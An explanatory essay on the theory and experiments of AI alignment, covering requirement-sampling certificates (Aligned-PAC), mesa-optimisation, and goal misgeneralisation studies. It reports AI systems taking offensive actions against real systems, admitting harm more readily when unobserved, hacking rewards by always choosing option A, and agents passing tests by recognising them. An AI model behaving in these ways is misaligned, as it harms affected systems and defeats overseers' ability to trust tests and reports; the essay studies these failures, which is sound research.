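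Suppose the help-desk system's reward is $w_1$ times the chance that a reply solves the problem, plus $w_2$ if the reply is flattering. The company wants to verify that the system ranks the thorough reply highest. If the system ranks the thorough reply above the careful one, $w_1$ must be positive, so it also ranks the thorough reply above the scripted one. If it also ranks the thorough reply above the flattering one, the thorough reply ranks highest. Two comparisons are therefore enough to verify any system of this kind, for all future conversations.

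The paper has a similar example in which a robot crosses an island. Two comparisons are enough to verify that any rational robot is aligned: it should prefer reaching its goal to continuing to walk on land, and prefer walking on land to entering the water. Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and human reward. The theorem assumes that the human can build any test environment and inspect everything the robot would do in it.

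These savings depend on the assumptions. If the help-desk system's reward has a third term, such as one for misleading customers about the warranty, the two answers no longer determine which reply it ranks highest. If the tester can only watch a robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently next time. In a driving simulation with an artificial human, the best tests were 100% accurate, including one with only six questions. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

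Testing a model by asking about its preferences also works only if its answers predict its behaviour. Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed, as they repeatedly stated, that the systems were simulated. It later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answers.

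## Can many partial proxies replace one perfect objective?

The tests in the previous section need either a reviewer who can judge a whole course of events or a known set of features that covers everything the tester cares about. A company that has neither can often still list some of what it wants. For example, a help desk could require its system to solve at least 75% of router problems, flatter at most 2% of angry customers and quote the warranty correctly in 99% of the conversations that mention it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua built a theory around such lists in October 2026. They ask whether a system that meets the requirements it was trained on will also meet requirements it has never encountered.

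### Sampling requirements as well as examples

Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends *PAC (probably approximately correct) learning*, the standard theory of learning from examples. A learner draws examples from an unknown distribution and picks a model from a fixed set. The set is PAC learnable if, for any error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution, to find with probability at least $1-\delta$ a model whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest in the set. As Chamon and Ribeiro explain in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), a set is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. With $d=10$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, that is about 5,200 examples, up to a constant factor.

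This guarantee covers only the loss and the distribution that the learner trained on. Aligned-PAC replaces them with a probability distribution $\mathcal T$ over *requirements*. A requirement is a triple $(\ell,D,\tau)$, made up of a loss, a distribution of examples and an acceptable-loss threshold. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also call the triple a proxy.) The aim is to find a model $h$ that minimises

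$$\mathbb P_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big],$$

the probability that the model violates a requirement drawn at random from $\mathcal T$.

The earlier example of two driving models shows what the thresholds do. Suppose model A has an imitation loss of 0.10 on ordinary roads and collides in half of the rare hazards it meets, while model B has a loss of 0.16 and collides in 5% of them (the numbers are invented). Training on the average loss would select A because hazards are so rare.

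Now suppose the designers require an imitation loss of at most 0.20 on ordinary roads and a collision rate of at most 0.10 on a distribution that consists entirely of hazards. A violates the hazard requirement, and B meets both. Lowering A's imitation loss from 0.10 to 0.05 wouldn't help, because A already meets the imitation requirement. The rarity of hazards also stops mattering, because the hazard requirement is weighted by its probability under $\mathcal T$, which the designers choose.

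The objective still allows trade-offs between requirements. Suppose $\mathcal T$ contains 100 equally likely requirements, one about hazards and the rest about comfort. A car that violates only the hazard requirement has a violation probability of 1%, while a car that violates only two comfort requirements has one of 2%, so the more dangerous car scores better. The designers can fix this by giving the hazard requirement more weight, but then they must again decide how much each part of the target matters.

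### Estimating the misalignment gap

Once training is over, the designers want to know whether success on the training requirements extends to the rest of $\mathcal T$. For this purpose, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each violation by the square of the excess over the threshold. If $r_t(h)$ is the model's expected loss on requirement $t$, its risk over a distribution $\mathcal Q$ of requirements is

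$$R(h;\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\max(r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0)^2\big].$$

The *misalignment gap* is $R(h;\mathcal T)-R(h;\mathcal T_{tr})$, where $\mathcal T_{tr}$ gives equal weight to each training requirement. A large gap means the training results overstate how well the model does in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a model that violates every requirement by the same amount has no gap.

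The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw $N$ requirements from each distribution, test the model on $k$ fresh examples of each, and subtract one average score from the other. This estimate is biased, and increasing $N$ doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the model's loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the threshold is ½. The model exactly meets the requirement, so the true score is 0. But with one example per requirement, half the time the measured loss is 1, which gives an excess of ½ and a squared excess of ¼, so the average score is 1/8. With $k$ examples per requirement, it is $1/(8k)$ for any $N$.

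To estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, the simple method therefore needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ requirements and about $1/\epsilon$ examples per requirement, so the total number of examples grows like $1/\epsilon^3$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence, the theorem gives about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A precision of 0.01 is reasonable because a model that exceeds every threshold by 0.1 has a risk of only 0.01.

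Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reduce the growth to $1/\epsilon^2$ with a multilevel estimator. It starts with a rough score based on one example per requirement, then adds corrections for using two examples instead of one, four instead of two, and so on. Each correction compares the score from a whole sample with the average of the scores from its two halves. In the coin-flip case, the rough score averages 1/8 and the corrections average −1/16, −1/32 and so on, so the sum approaches the true value of 0. Later corrections use more examples, but they vary so little that a few requirements are enough to estimate them.

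With the constants in the proofs, the multilevel method needs fewer examples than the simple method only at very high precision, when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0015. At $\epsilon=0.01$, it needs about 440 million examples, over six times as many as the simple method. The constants are probably larger than necessary, so a practical version might do better.

In general, no method can improve on the $1/\epsilon^2$ growth in the number of examples or requirements. Suppose $\mathcal T$ contains one kind of requirement that the model always meets and another that it always violates. Deciding whether the violated kind makes up 50% or 53% of $\mathcal T$ is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, and the number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. This holds even if we know the exact score of each requirement we draw.

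### A certificate from 120 requirements

It takes much less data to certify that violations are rare than to measure a gap precisely. The designers draw $n$ requirements and test the model on $k$ fresh examples of each. They accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\log 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil,\qquad n=\left\lceil\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil$$

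are enough to rule out, with confidence $1-\delta$, a model that violates more than a share $\epsilon$ of requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$.

For a margin of 0.1, a violation rate of 5% and 95% confidence, this gives 35 examples for each of 120 requirements, or 4,200 in total. With 35 examples, Hoeffding's inequality ensures that a requirement violated by more than 0.1 fails its check at least half the time. If more than 5% of requirements have such violations, each check has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance that all 120 checks miss is below 5%. If the designers could measure each expected loss exactly, 60 requirements would be enough, so allowing for noisy measurements doubles the number of requirements to check.

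A margin of 0.1 is too loose for safety requirements. If the collision rate in hazards must be at most 1%, the certificate permits 11%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples per requirement to 3,466 and the total to about 416,000. The certificate also permits violations of any size on up to 5% of requirements. If the hazard requirement has a probability of 1% under $\mathcal T$, all 120 draws have a 30% chance of missing it.

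Good models can easily fail the test. A model whose true loss equals the threshold fails a check about half the time, so it has almost no chance of passing all 120 checks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model has at least an even chance of passing them all if its true losses are all about 0.28 below their thresholds. With 1,000 examples per requirement, a margin of about 0.05 is enough.

Like the earlier sampling test of policies, all these guarantees require the designers to stop changing the model before they draw the test requirements. If they then use the results to improve the model, they need to draw new requirements.

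### Training by reweighting requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method called *proxy-boosting*. It repeatedly trains a model on a weighted average of the losses and shifts weight towards the requirements that the models keep violating. The method assumes that a single model in the set meets almost every requirement in $\mathcal T$ with some common slack $\gamma$. It also assumes that, for any weights, ordinary training finds a model whose weighted loss is within some $\xi<\gamma$ of the lowest possible.

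1. Give the $n$ training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of the expected losses.
3. Test that model on fresh examples of each requirement, and record how far its loss is above or below the threshold.
4. Multiply each requirement's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the recorded excess (negative if the loss is below the threshold) and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
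5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $B$ rounds. The final system picks one of the $B$ models at random each time someone uses it.

Suppose there are nine requirements for different ordinary roads and one for hazards, and A and B are the only models. With equal weights, A's average loss is 0.14 and B's is 0.149, so training returns A. A's loss is 0.10 below the threshold on each ordinary road and 0.40 above the threshold for hazards. With $\eta=0.2$, each round that returns A raises the weight of the hazard requirement by about 10% relative to the others. After two rounds, that weight is high enough that training returns B. With exact measurements, 100 rounds return B 96 times and A four times. The resulting system has a collision rate of 0.068 in hazards, which meets the threshold of 0.10.

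But on 4% of drives the car would run model A, which hits half the hazards it meets. The guarantee covers the average over the system's random choice, not each model it might choose. In this example the designers could use B alone, since it meets every requirement, but the theorem doesn't ensure that any single trained model will meet them all.

In general, let $\rho=\gamma-\xi$ be the slack left over after allowing for imperfect training. With one fresh example per requirement in each round, $\eta=\rho/2$ and

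$$B\ge\frac{32\log((n+1)/\delta)}{\rho^2},$$

the system's expected loss is at least $\rho/4$ below the threshold on every training requirement, with probability $1-\delta$. For 100 requirements, $\rho=0.1$ and 95% confidence, this means about 24,400 rounds, each of which trains a model. Even with exact measurements, the proof needs about 920 rounds just to guarantee that the system meets every threshold. Those numbers are feasible for small models but not for large language models.

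The assumptions are also hard to check. If two requirements conflict, such as short journey times and wide safety margins, there may be no model that meets both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the assumption about training as a premise and don't claim that standard methods always satisfy it.

### How many requirements must a learner see?

The boosting guarantee covers only the training requirements. A learner could meet all of them and still violate most of the others in $\mathcal T$, just as a model can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the number of requirements a learner needs its *proxy complexity*. They leave the general question open for learning, as opposed to testing a finished model.

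The question has an easy answer if the set of models is finite and we can measure every expected loss exactly. A model that violates more than a share $\epsilon$ of requirements meets $n$ random ones with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $n$ is at least $\log(|\mathcal H|/\delta)/\epsilon$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of models, the chance that any such model meets all $n$ is at most $\delta$. For a neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each and $\epsilon=0.05$, this is about 220 billion requirements. Bounds of this kind are far too pessimistic about ordinary learning, where large networks generalise from much less data than the bounds require. The networks may not generalise as well across requirements, and this probably depends on how much the requirements have in common.

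Control engineers have a more precise answer for convex problems. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the *scenario approach*, which replaces an uncertain constraint with $N$ random instances of it and finds the best solution that satisfies them all. A formula gives a value of $N$ for which the solution will probably satisfy most new instances too. A common version is $N=2(\log(1/\delta)+v)/\epsilon$, where $v$ is the number of decision variables, $\epsilon$ is the allowed violation rate and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With ten variables, a violation rate of 5% and 95% confidence, 520 instances are enough. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) shows how a very small sample can mislead, with a solution that satisfies all five sampled constraints but violates a new one with probability 20%. The formula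 doesn't apply to training a neural network, which is not a convex problem.

Chamon and Ribeiro had already studied learning under a fixed list of requirements of the Aligned-PAC form, each with its own loss, distribution and threshold. They proved that, for bounded losses, a set of models is learnable under such constraints exactly when it is PAC learnable, with about the same number of examples from each distribution as ordinary PAC learning. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) notes that the number of examples may also depend on the number of constraints. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that, for neural networks, it may still be hard in practice to find any model that meets the constraints. Their learner has data for every requirement, so they don't address unseen requirements.

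Multi-distribution learning also works with a fixed list, but it keeps the loss the same and varies only the data. It aims to minimise the worst expected loss over $k$ distributions. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, proved that about $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough, apart from slowly growing factors. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=100$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, that is 440,000 examples, compared with 40 million if we sample enough from each distribution to judge every model on it. Peng's method shifts weight towards the distributions with the highest losses, an established technique that proxy-boosting adapts to thresholds.

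These savings can disappear when labels are noisy. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) considers the case in which random labelling errors make even the best model wrong on, say, a quarter of examples. Learning from a single distribution then takes about $d/\epsilon$ examples. With $k$ distributions, the learner also has to verify that its model is good enough on each one, which adds about $k/\epsilon^2$ examples unless learning each distribution separately takes fewer examples overall. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, learning takes about 100,000 examples and verification about a million. This could affect any system that has to meet many requirements judged by fallible people.

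The closest precedent for a population of requirements is Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in a journal in 2000). In Baxter's model, a learner draws tasks from a distribution over tasks, then draws examples of each task. In an experiment he describes, a system for recognising Japanese characters learned a measure of similarity from 400 characters and then used it to learn 2,600 new ones. His main theorem gives how many tasks are enough for success to carry over to new tasks. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, that number is at least 520,000, although the constants in such theorems are usually much larger than necessary.

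Baxter's theorem doesn't answer the question for Aligned-PAC, where one fixed model has to meet the new requirement without further training. His learner looks for a good *set* of models, then uses examples of each new task to pick a different model for it. The similarity measure carries over to a new character, but the system still needs an example of that character.

### Has alignment become a problem of generalisation?

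Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe their central proposal as reducing alignment to generalisation. That claim is too strong by the usual standard in computer science, where reducing one problem to another means that a solution to the second would solve the first.

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 requirements for the company, based on the instruction that customers should leave satisfied. Each sets a minimum average rating, of up to 0.85, for some product, language or type of fault. A system that flatters everyone averages 0.90 in every one of these categories, so it meets all 10,000 requirements and would meet any others from the same source. Its misalignment gap is zero and it is very likely to pass the certificate, but it solves only 20% of problems. The system generalises fully across requirements without being any better aligned than before.

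Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen distribution and that the framework "does not solve alignment in full". They suggest that AI agents could write requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that an agent may share blind spots with the system it is testing. An agent that adapts its requirements to the system's failures might find more problems, but it would break the assumption that the test requirements come from a fixed distribution. The number of requirements is also a poor measure of coverage, since thousands of them may be near-duplicates.

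The framework does address overfitting to particular requirements. A coding agent might pass its training tests by recognising them and returning the expected answers. Rerunning those tests would not expose this, but new tests probably would. Holding out whole requirements, as well as examples, is therefore good practice even without a theory of how many are needed. It tests generalisation from the training requirements to $\mathcal T$, but making $\mathcal T$ match what people meant remains as hard as writing the alignment verifier in the 2020 definition.

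Separate requirements may still be easier to write than a single objective. The company could add a requirement for solved problems without deciding how many solved problems are worth one point of customer satisfaction. With that requirement in $\mathcal T$, constant flattery would fail.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

People may disagree about how well a system meets each item on a long list. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication agreement requires. The model has $N$ agents, both people and AI systems, and $M$ objectives, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about the state. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' estimates of each objective differ by at most $\epsilon$.

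Nayebi's earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), describes the process for a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice might announce her current estimate of an objective. Rob rules out every state in which she would have announced a different estimate, updates his own and announces it. Alice then does the same with his announcement.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs on the order of

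$$M N^2\log(1/\epsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Ten times as many objectives need ten times as many bits, and twice as many agents need four times as many. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that designers should seek consensus on a small set of objectives instead.

The bound is less forbidding than this conclusion suggests. With 100 agents, 1,000 objectives and $\epsilon=0.01$, it comes to about 8 megabytes, up to a constant factor. A computer could send that almost instantly, although people would struggle to supply their share through individual judgements. The amount of data becomes unmanageable for computers too only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous. The bound also describes the worst case, and 1,000 objectives that overlap heavily might need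 far less.

The number of possible states, $D$, is a more serious obstacle. Nayebi proves a lower bound of order $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\epsilon))$ for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first establish common starting beliefs and no short message can shift beliefs too sharply. Here $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a customer produce about a billion states. If two agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on $D$.

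Nayebi also states that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The supporting theorem concerns agents who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about an extremely rare state, they may need exponentially many samples in $D$ to notice. This shows that limited sampling will miss some rare disagreements. Reward hacking would follow only if the reward were also wrong in the missed states and training reached them.

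Aligned-PAC reduces the work a long list of requirements takes by sampling from it. The certificate needs 120 requirements whether $\mathcal T$ contains a thousand or a billion, so people would only have to agree on how to judge those 120, but the system may still violate up to 5% of the rest.

### Which rewards can a system learn from labels?

No one has found an exact condition for when finitely many requirements are enough for a learner. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) gives one for the narrower problem of choosing a good answer from several candidates. In this setting, an unknown reward from a known class determines whether each answer is good or bad. The reference policy gives a good answer to any prompt with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner sees sample prompts, each with several labelled answers, and must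 then choose a good answer from unlabelled answers to a new prompt.

Whether this is possible depends on the class's *alignment dimension*. The class *shatters* a list of answer pairs, each responding to a single prompt, if for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward in the class labels all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list the class shatters. For example, the dimension is at least three if, for each of three products, either the careful reply or the scripted reply could be the only good one, regardless of which reply is good for the other two.

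Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any learner and any amount of data there is a case in which, with probability at least 2/7, the learner chooses bad answers at least an eighth of the time.

Choosing a good answer can be much easier than learning which answers are good. Suppose the careful reply is good for every customer, while the scripted reply is good for some and bad for others, with no pattern. No finite amount of data is enough to predict which new customers the scripted reply would suit, and the VC dimension of the class is infinite. But the class's alignment dimension is zero, because the careful reply can never be the bad one in a pair. Without any training data, the system can send the careful reply whenever it is a candidate and otherwise send the scripted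 one, which must be good if any candidate is.

The usual method of fitting a reward to the data and then choosing the highest-scoring answer can fail here. A reward that rates the scripted reply as good for every new customer fits the data perfectly. It scores the careful and scripted replies equally, so breaking ties the wrong way can produce a bad answer every time.

The method in the proof instead trains a model to pick the good answer from pairs that contain one good and one bad answer. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If there are $b$ bad candidates and the model picks correctly from every mixed pair, each good candidate beats all $b$ of them. A bad candidate can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most $b-1$ wins and can't come first.

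The method needs at least $\log(2/\epsilon)/\gamma$ candidates so that one of them is probably good. If only careful and thorough replies count as good, the help desk's reference policy produces a good reply 39% of the time, and ten candidates are enough for $\epsilon=0.05$. If only one reply in a thousand were good, the method would need about 3,700 candidates for each customer.

The theorem requires correct labels, so if customers label flattering replies as good, the system learns to choose them. It also assumes that people label each answer good or bad instead of comparing two answers. Hanneke and colleagues leave open both comparisons and rewards with more than two values.

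## Does an aligned objective produce an aligned model?

Even if people label every reply correctly, a reward only scores what a system does in the situations it meets during training. Many policies can earn the same score in training and behave very differently afterwards. AI safety researchers therefore distinguish *outer alignment* (whether the training objective matches what its designers want) from *inner alignment* (whether the trained model pursues that objective).

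The terms come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They were concerned with trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside them. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though its designer optimised it to keep water in, and most image classifiers aren't either. A neural network that plans ahead might be one. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The loss or reward that drives training is the *base objective*. If the network plans perfectly, training solves

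$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy it computes. The base objective affects the choice of $\theta$ only through the policy, so training can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

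Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red, and an agent earns a point for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both earn the maximum score. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, only the door-seeking agent does what the programmers intended. The red-seeking agent is *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

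### Robots that clean for the wrong reason

The proxies in earlier sections were objectives that engineers chose. A mesa-optimiser can also acquire a proxy for the base objective during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this *proxy alignment* and illustrate it with cleaning robots.

In *side-effect alignment*, pursuing the mesa-objective happens to raise the base objective. Suppose a robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping leaves the floor clean, so the robot does well in training. If it later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

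In *instrumental alignment*, causation runs the other way. Another robot maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot cleans as a means to an end. If it later comes across a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

More generally, the two objectives may have a common cause. If increasing some quantity $X$ raises both objectives in training, the robot will increase $X$ to raise its mesa-objective, which also raises the base objective. This fails when the robot can raise its mesa-objective in deployment without increasing $X$.

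A robot can even do well because of a false belief. Suppose its objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that cleaning makes dirt cease to exist. It will clean until it learns that the dirt still exists, so a more accurate picture of the world makes it less useful.

More informative training data doesn't always help. Suppose a lamp comes on ten seconds after someone presses a button, and there is no other way to light it. An agent is rewarded for light. An agent that maximises light and one that maximises button presses will both press as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training selects on behaviour, and the two agents behave identically.

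Hubinger and colleagues suspected that training would often favour proxies because pursuing them takes less calculation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring directly about pain is much simpler. They acknowledged that no complete theory explained when pseudo-alignment occurs.

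### Aligned in the limit of unlimited data

Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, later defined outer alignment without mentioning mesa-optimisers. An objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned, which roughly means that the model is trying to do what people want. The definition resembles $(\epsilon,\delta)$-alignment with both tolerances set to zero, except that $(\epsilon,\delta)$-alignment applies to courses of events instead of models. The help desk's ratings are not outer aligned, because a model that constantly flatters is optimal under them.

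Critics objected that any real data set is finite. A lookup table that stores the best answer to every input in the data achieves the lowest possible loss, but its answers to other inputs may not be sensible. If such a table counts as unaligned, then no objective is outer aligned.

Hubinger answered that the data in his definition include every input the model is given, in deployment as well as in training. A table that covers only the training inputs therefore fails the condition as soon as it gets a new input wrong. A table that also had the best answer to every deployment input would still meet the condition, but it would never be given an input it handles badly. A table isn't trying to do anything, so it seems right to object that it can't be aligned in the sense of intentions, but this matters little to anyone who only cares what the model does.

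Outer alignment is a weaker assurance than it may sound, because its definition assumes away every failure to generalise from training to deployment. A model that behaves well in training but badly in deployment must have a poor loss on some deployment input, so it isn't optimal and doesn't count against the objective. Hubinger also accepts that the concept starts to break down when the original reward has no clear meaning in parts of the world where the system will act.

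### Alignment as a ratio

In 2020 Edouard Harris tried to turn inner alignment into a number that researchers could calculate during training. He treated gradient descent itself, not the trained network, as the mesa-optimiser, with the human designer as the base optimiser. Let $L(t)$ be the loss after $t$ steps, and let $G(t)$ be the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components. Gradient descent stops when $G$ reaches zero, whether or not the loss is as low as it could be. Harris therefore took $G$ to be what gradient descent really minimises, and defined alignment as the ratio of progress on the two objectives:

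$$\alpha=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L(t)-L(0)\big)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(G(t)-G(0)\big)}.$$

Suppose two training runs both start with a loss of 5 and a gradient size of 10, and the gradient falls to zero in both. The first run settles at a loss of 2, while the second gets stuck at 4. The ratio of the drop in loss to the drop in gradient size is 0.3 for the first run and 0.1 for the second, which matches the intuition that the first run served the designer better.

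In the comments on the post, a reader questioned whether $G$ was the real objective. Harris replied that $G$, like any measure of utility, was unique only up to rescaling, so his alignment ratio was not uniquely defined either. Suppose we recorded every parameter in units a tenth as large and adjusted the learning rate to match. The run would be the same at every step, but $G$ would be a tenth as large, and the two ratios would be 3 and 1.

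The first run is still three times as aligned as the second by this measure, but using the ratio only to compare runs can also mislead. Take a loss of $\cos\theta$ with a single parameter $\theta$. A run that starts at $\theta=0.001$, near the maximum, lowers the loss from 1 to −1 while the gradient size goes from 0.001 to 0, so its ratio is 2,000. A run that starts halfway down has a ratio of 1. Both end at the same minimum. The gradient also grows much larger partway through the run that starts near the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this run was minimising the gradient.

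### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments have mostly studied *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. This is a broader problem than misaligned mesa-optimisers, because the trained model needn't run any internal search. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

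Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

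"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain the agent's behavior, so the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The training algorithm also produces a *critic*, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest at the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

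The reward was correct, since every level rewarded getting the coin, but a policy of going to the right-hand end earned just as much in training as a policy of going to the coin. In a domain-adaptation bound, this would appear as a large divergence term, because the two policies agree in training and disagree in the test. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents generalised much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

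### When the revealing cases are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where the training data distinguish the two goals, but only occasionally. The paper calls a situation *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount $C$. A share $\alpha$ of training situations and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment situations are distinguishing. In the rest, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.

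Suppose the help desk now has a perfect reward, which is 1 if the system solves the problem and 0 otherwise. In 99% of training conversations, restarting the router fixes the fault, and the other 1% need something else. A system that recommends a restart to everyone loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best may return this one. Then the company launches a new router, and 90% of faults need a different fix. If recommending a restart loses more than 0.50 in each of those conversations, the system's regret is more than 0.45. In general, by the theorem, ordinary training can return a policy with a deployment regret above $\beta C$ whenever $\alpha$ is no larger than the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for imperfect training.

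Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the situations in which the current policy has the most regret. This helps when ordinary training includes too few situations that reveal the policy's flaws. If the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under this *minimax regret* objective, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation the adversary could have chosen, however often each occurs after deployment. But the adversary must be able to produce the situations that would reveal a flaw, and the reward must be correct in them.

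In the experiments, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it was enough for 1% of training mazes to have the cheese off the dish. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. The strongest one, which could alter mazes and was given the best achievable score in each, did well even when only one training maze in 100,000 had the cheese away from its usual place.

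Practical methods have to estimate that best score. In a third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it used the highest score the agent had achieved so far as its estimate. The agent rarely happened to score well in the distinguishing mazes, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there.

### When the answer is always A

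Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the correct option, which was always A during training. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

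Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy under the same reward, but size alone didn't predict which models were susceptible.

Some models could still do the maths. A language model judged that on 66% of questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave reasoning that supported the right answer but selected a wrong option. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but after training on shuffled options the two figures were only 6% and zero.

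The tendency to choose A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time on average, up from 27%. On one question that offered a choice between doing something harmful and doing honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. After 200 further training steps on shuffled maths questions, the models from two of the three training runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

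"Always choose A" looks more like a habit than a goal. An agent that dodges enemies on its way to the wrong place is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because it has to adapt its actions to each level. Mishra and colleagues do show that correct rewards can teach a language model something other than the task, and that more training on the same kind of problem may not fully undo this.

### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal?

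Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. The first is that the system is an agent with some reward function, and the second is that it follows some fixed policy without regard to any goal. Each explanation gives the behaviour a probability, averaged over possible reward functions in the first case and possible policies in the second. A system misgeneralises if it earns little reward in a new situation and its behaviour there is more probable under the first explanation than the second.

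In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system that walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a system that had memorised its moves and got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments the calculation is intractable and it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for the possible goals.

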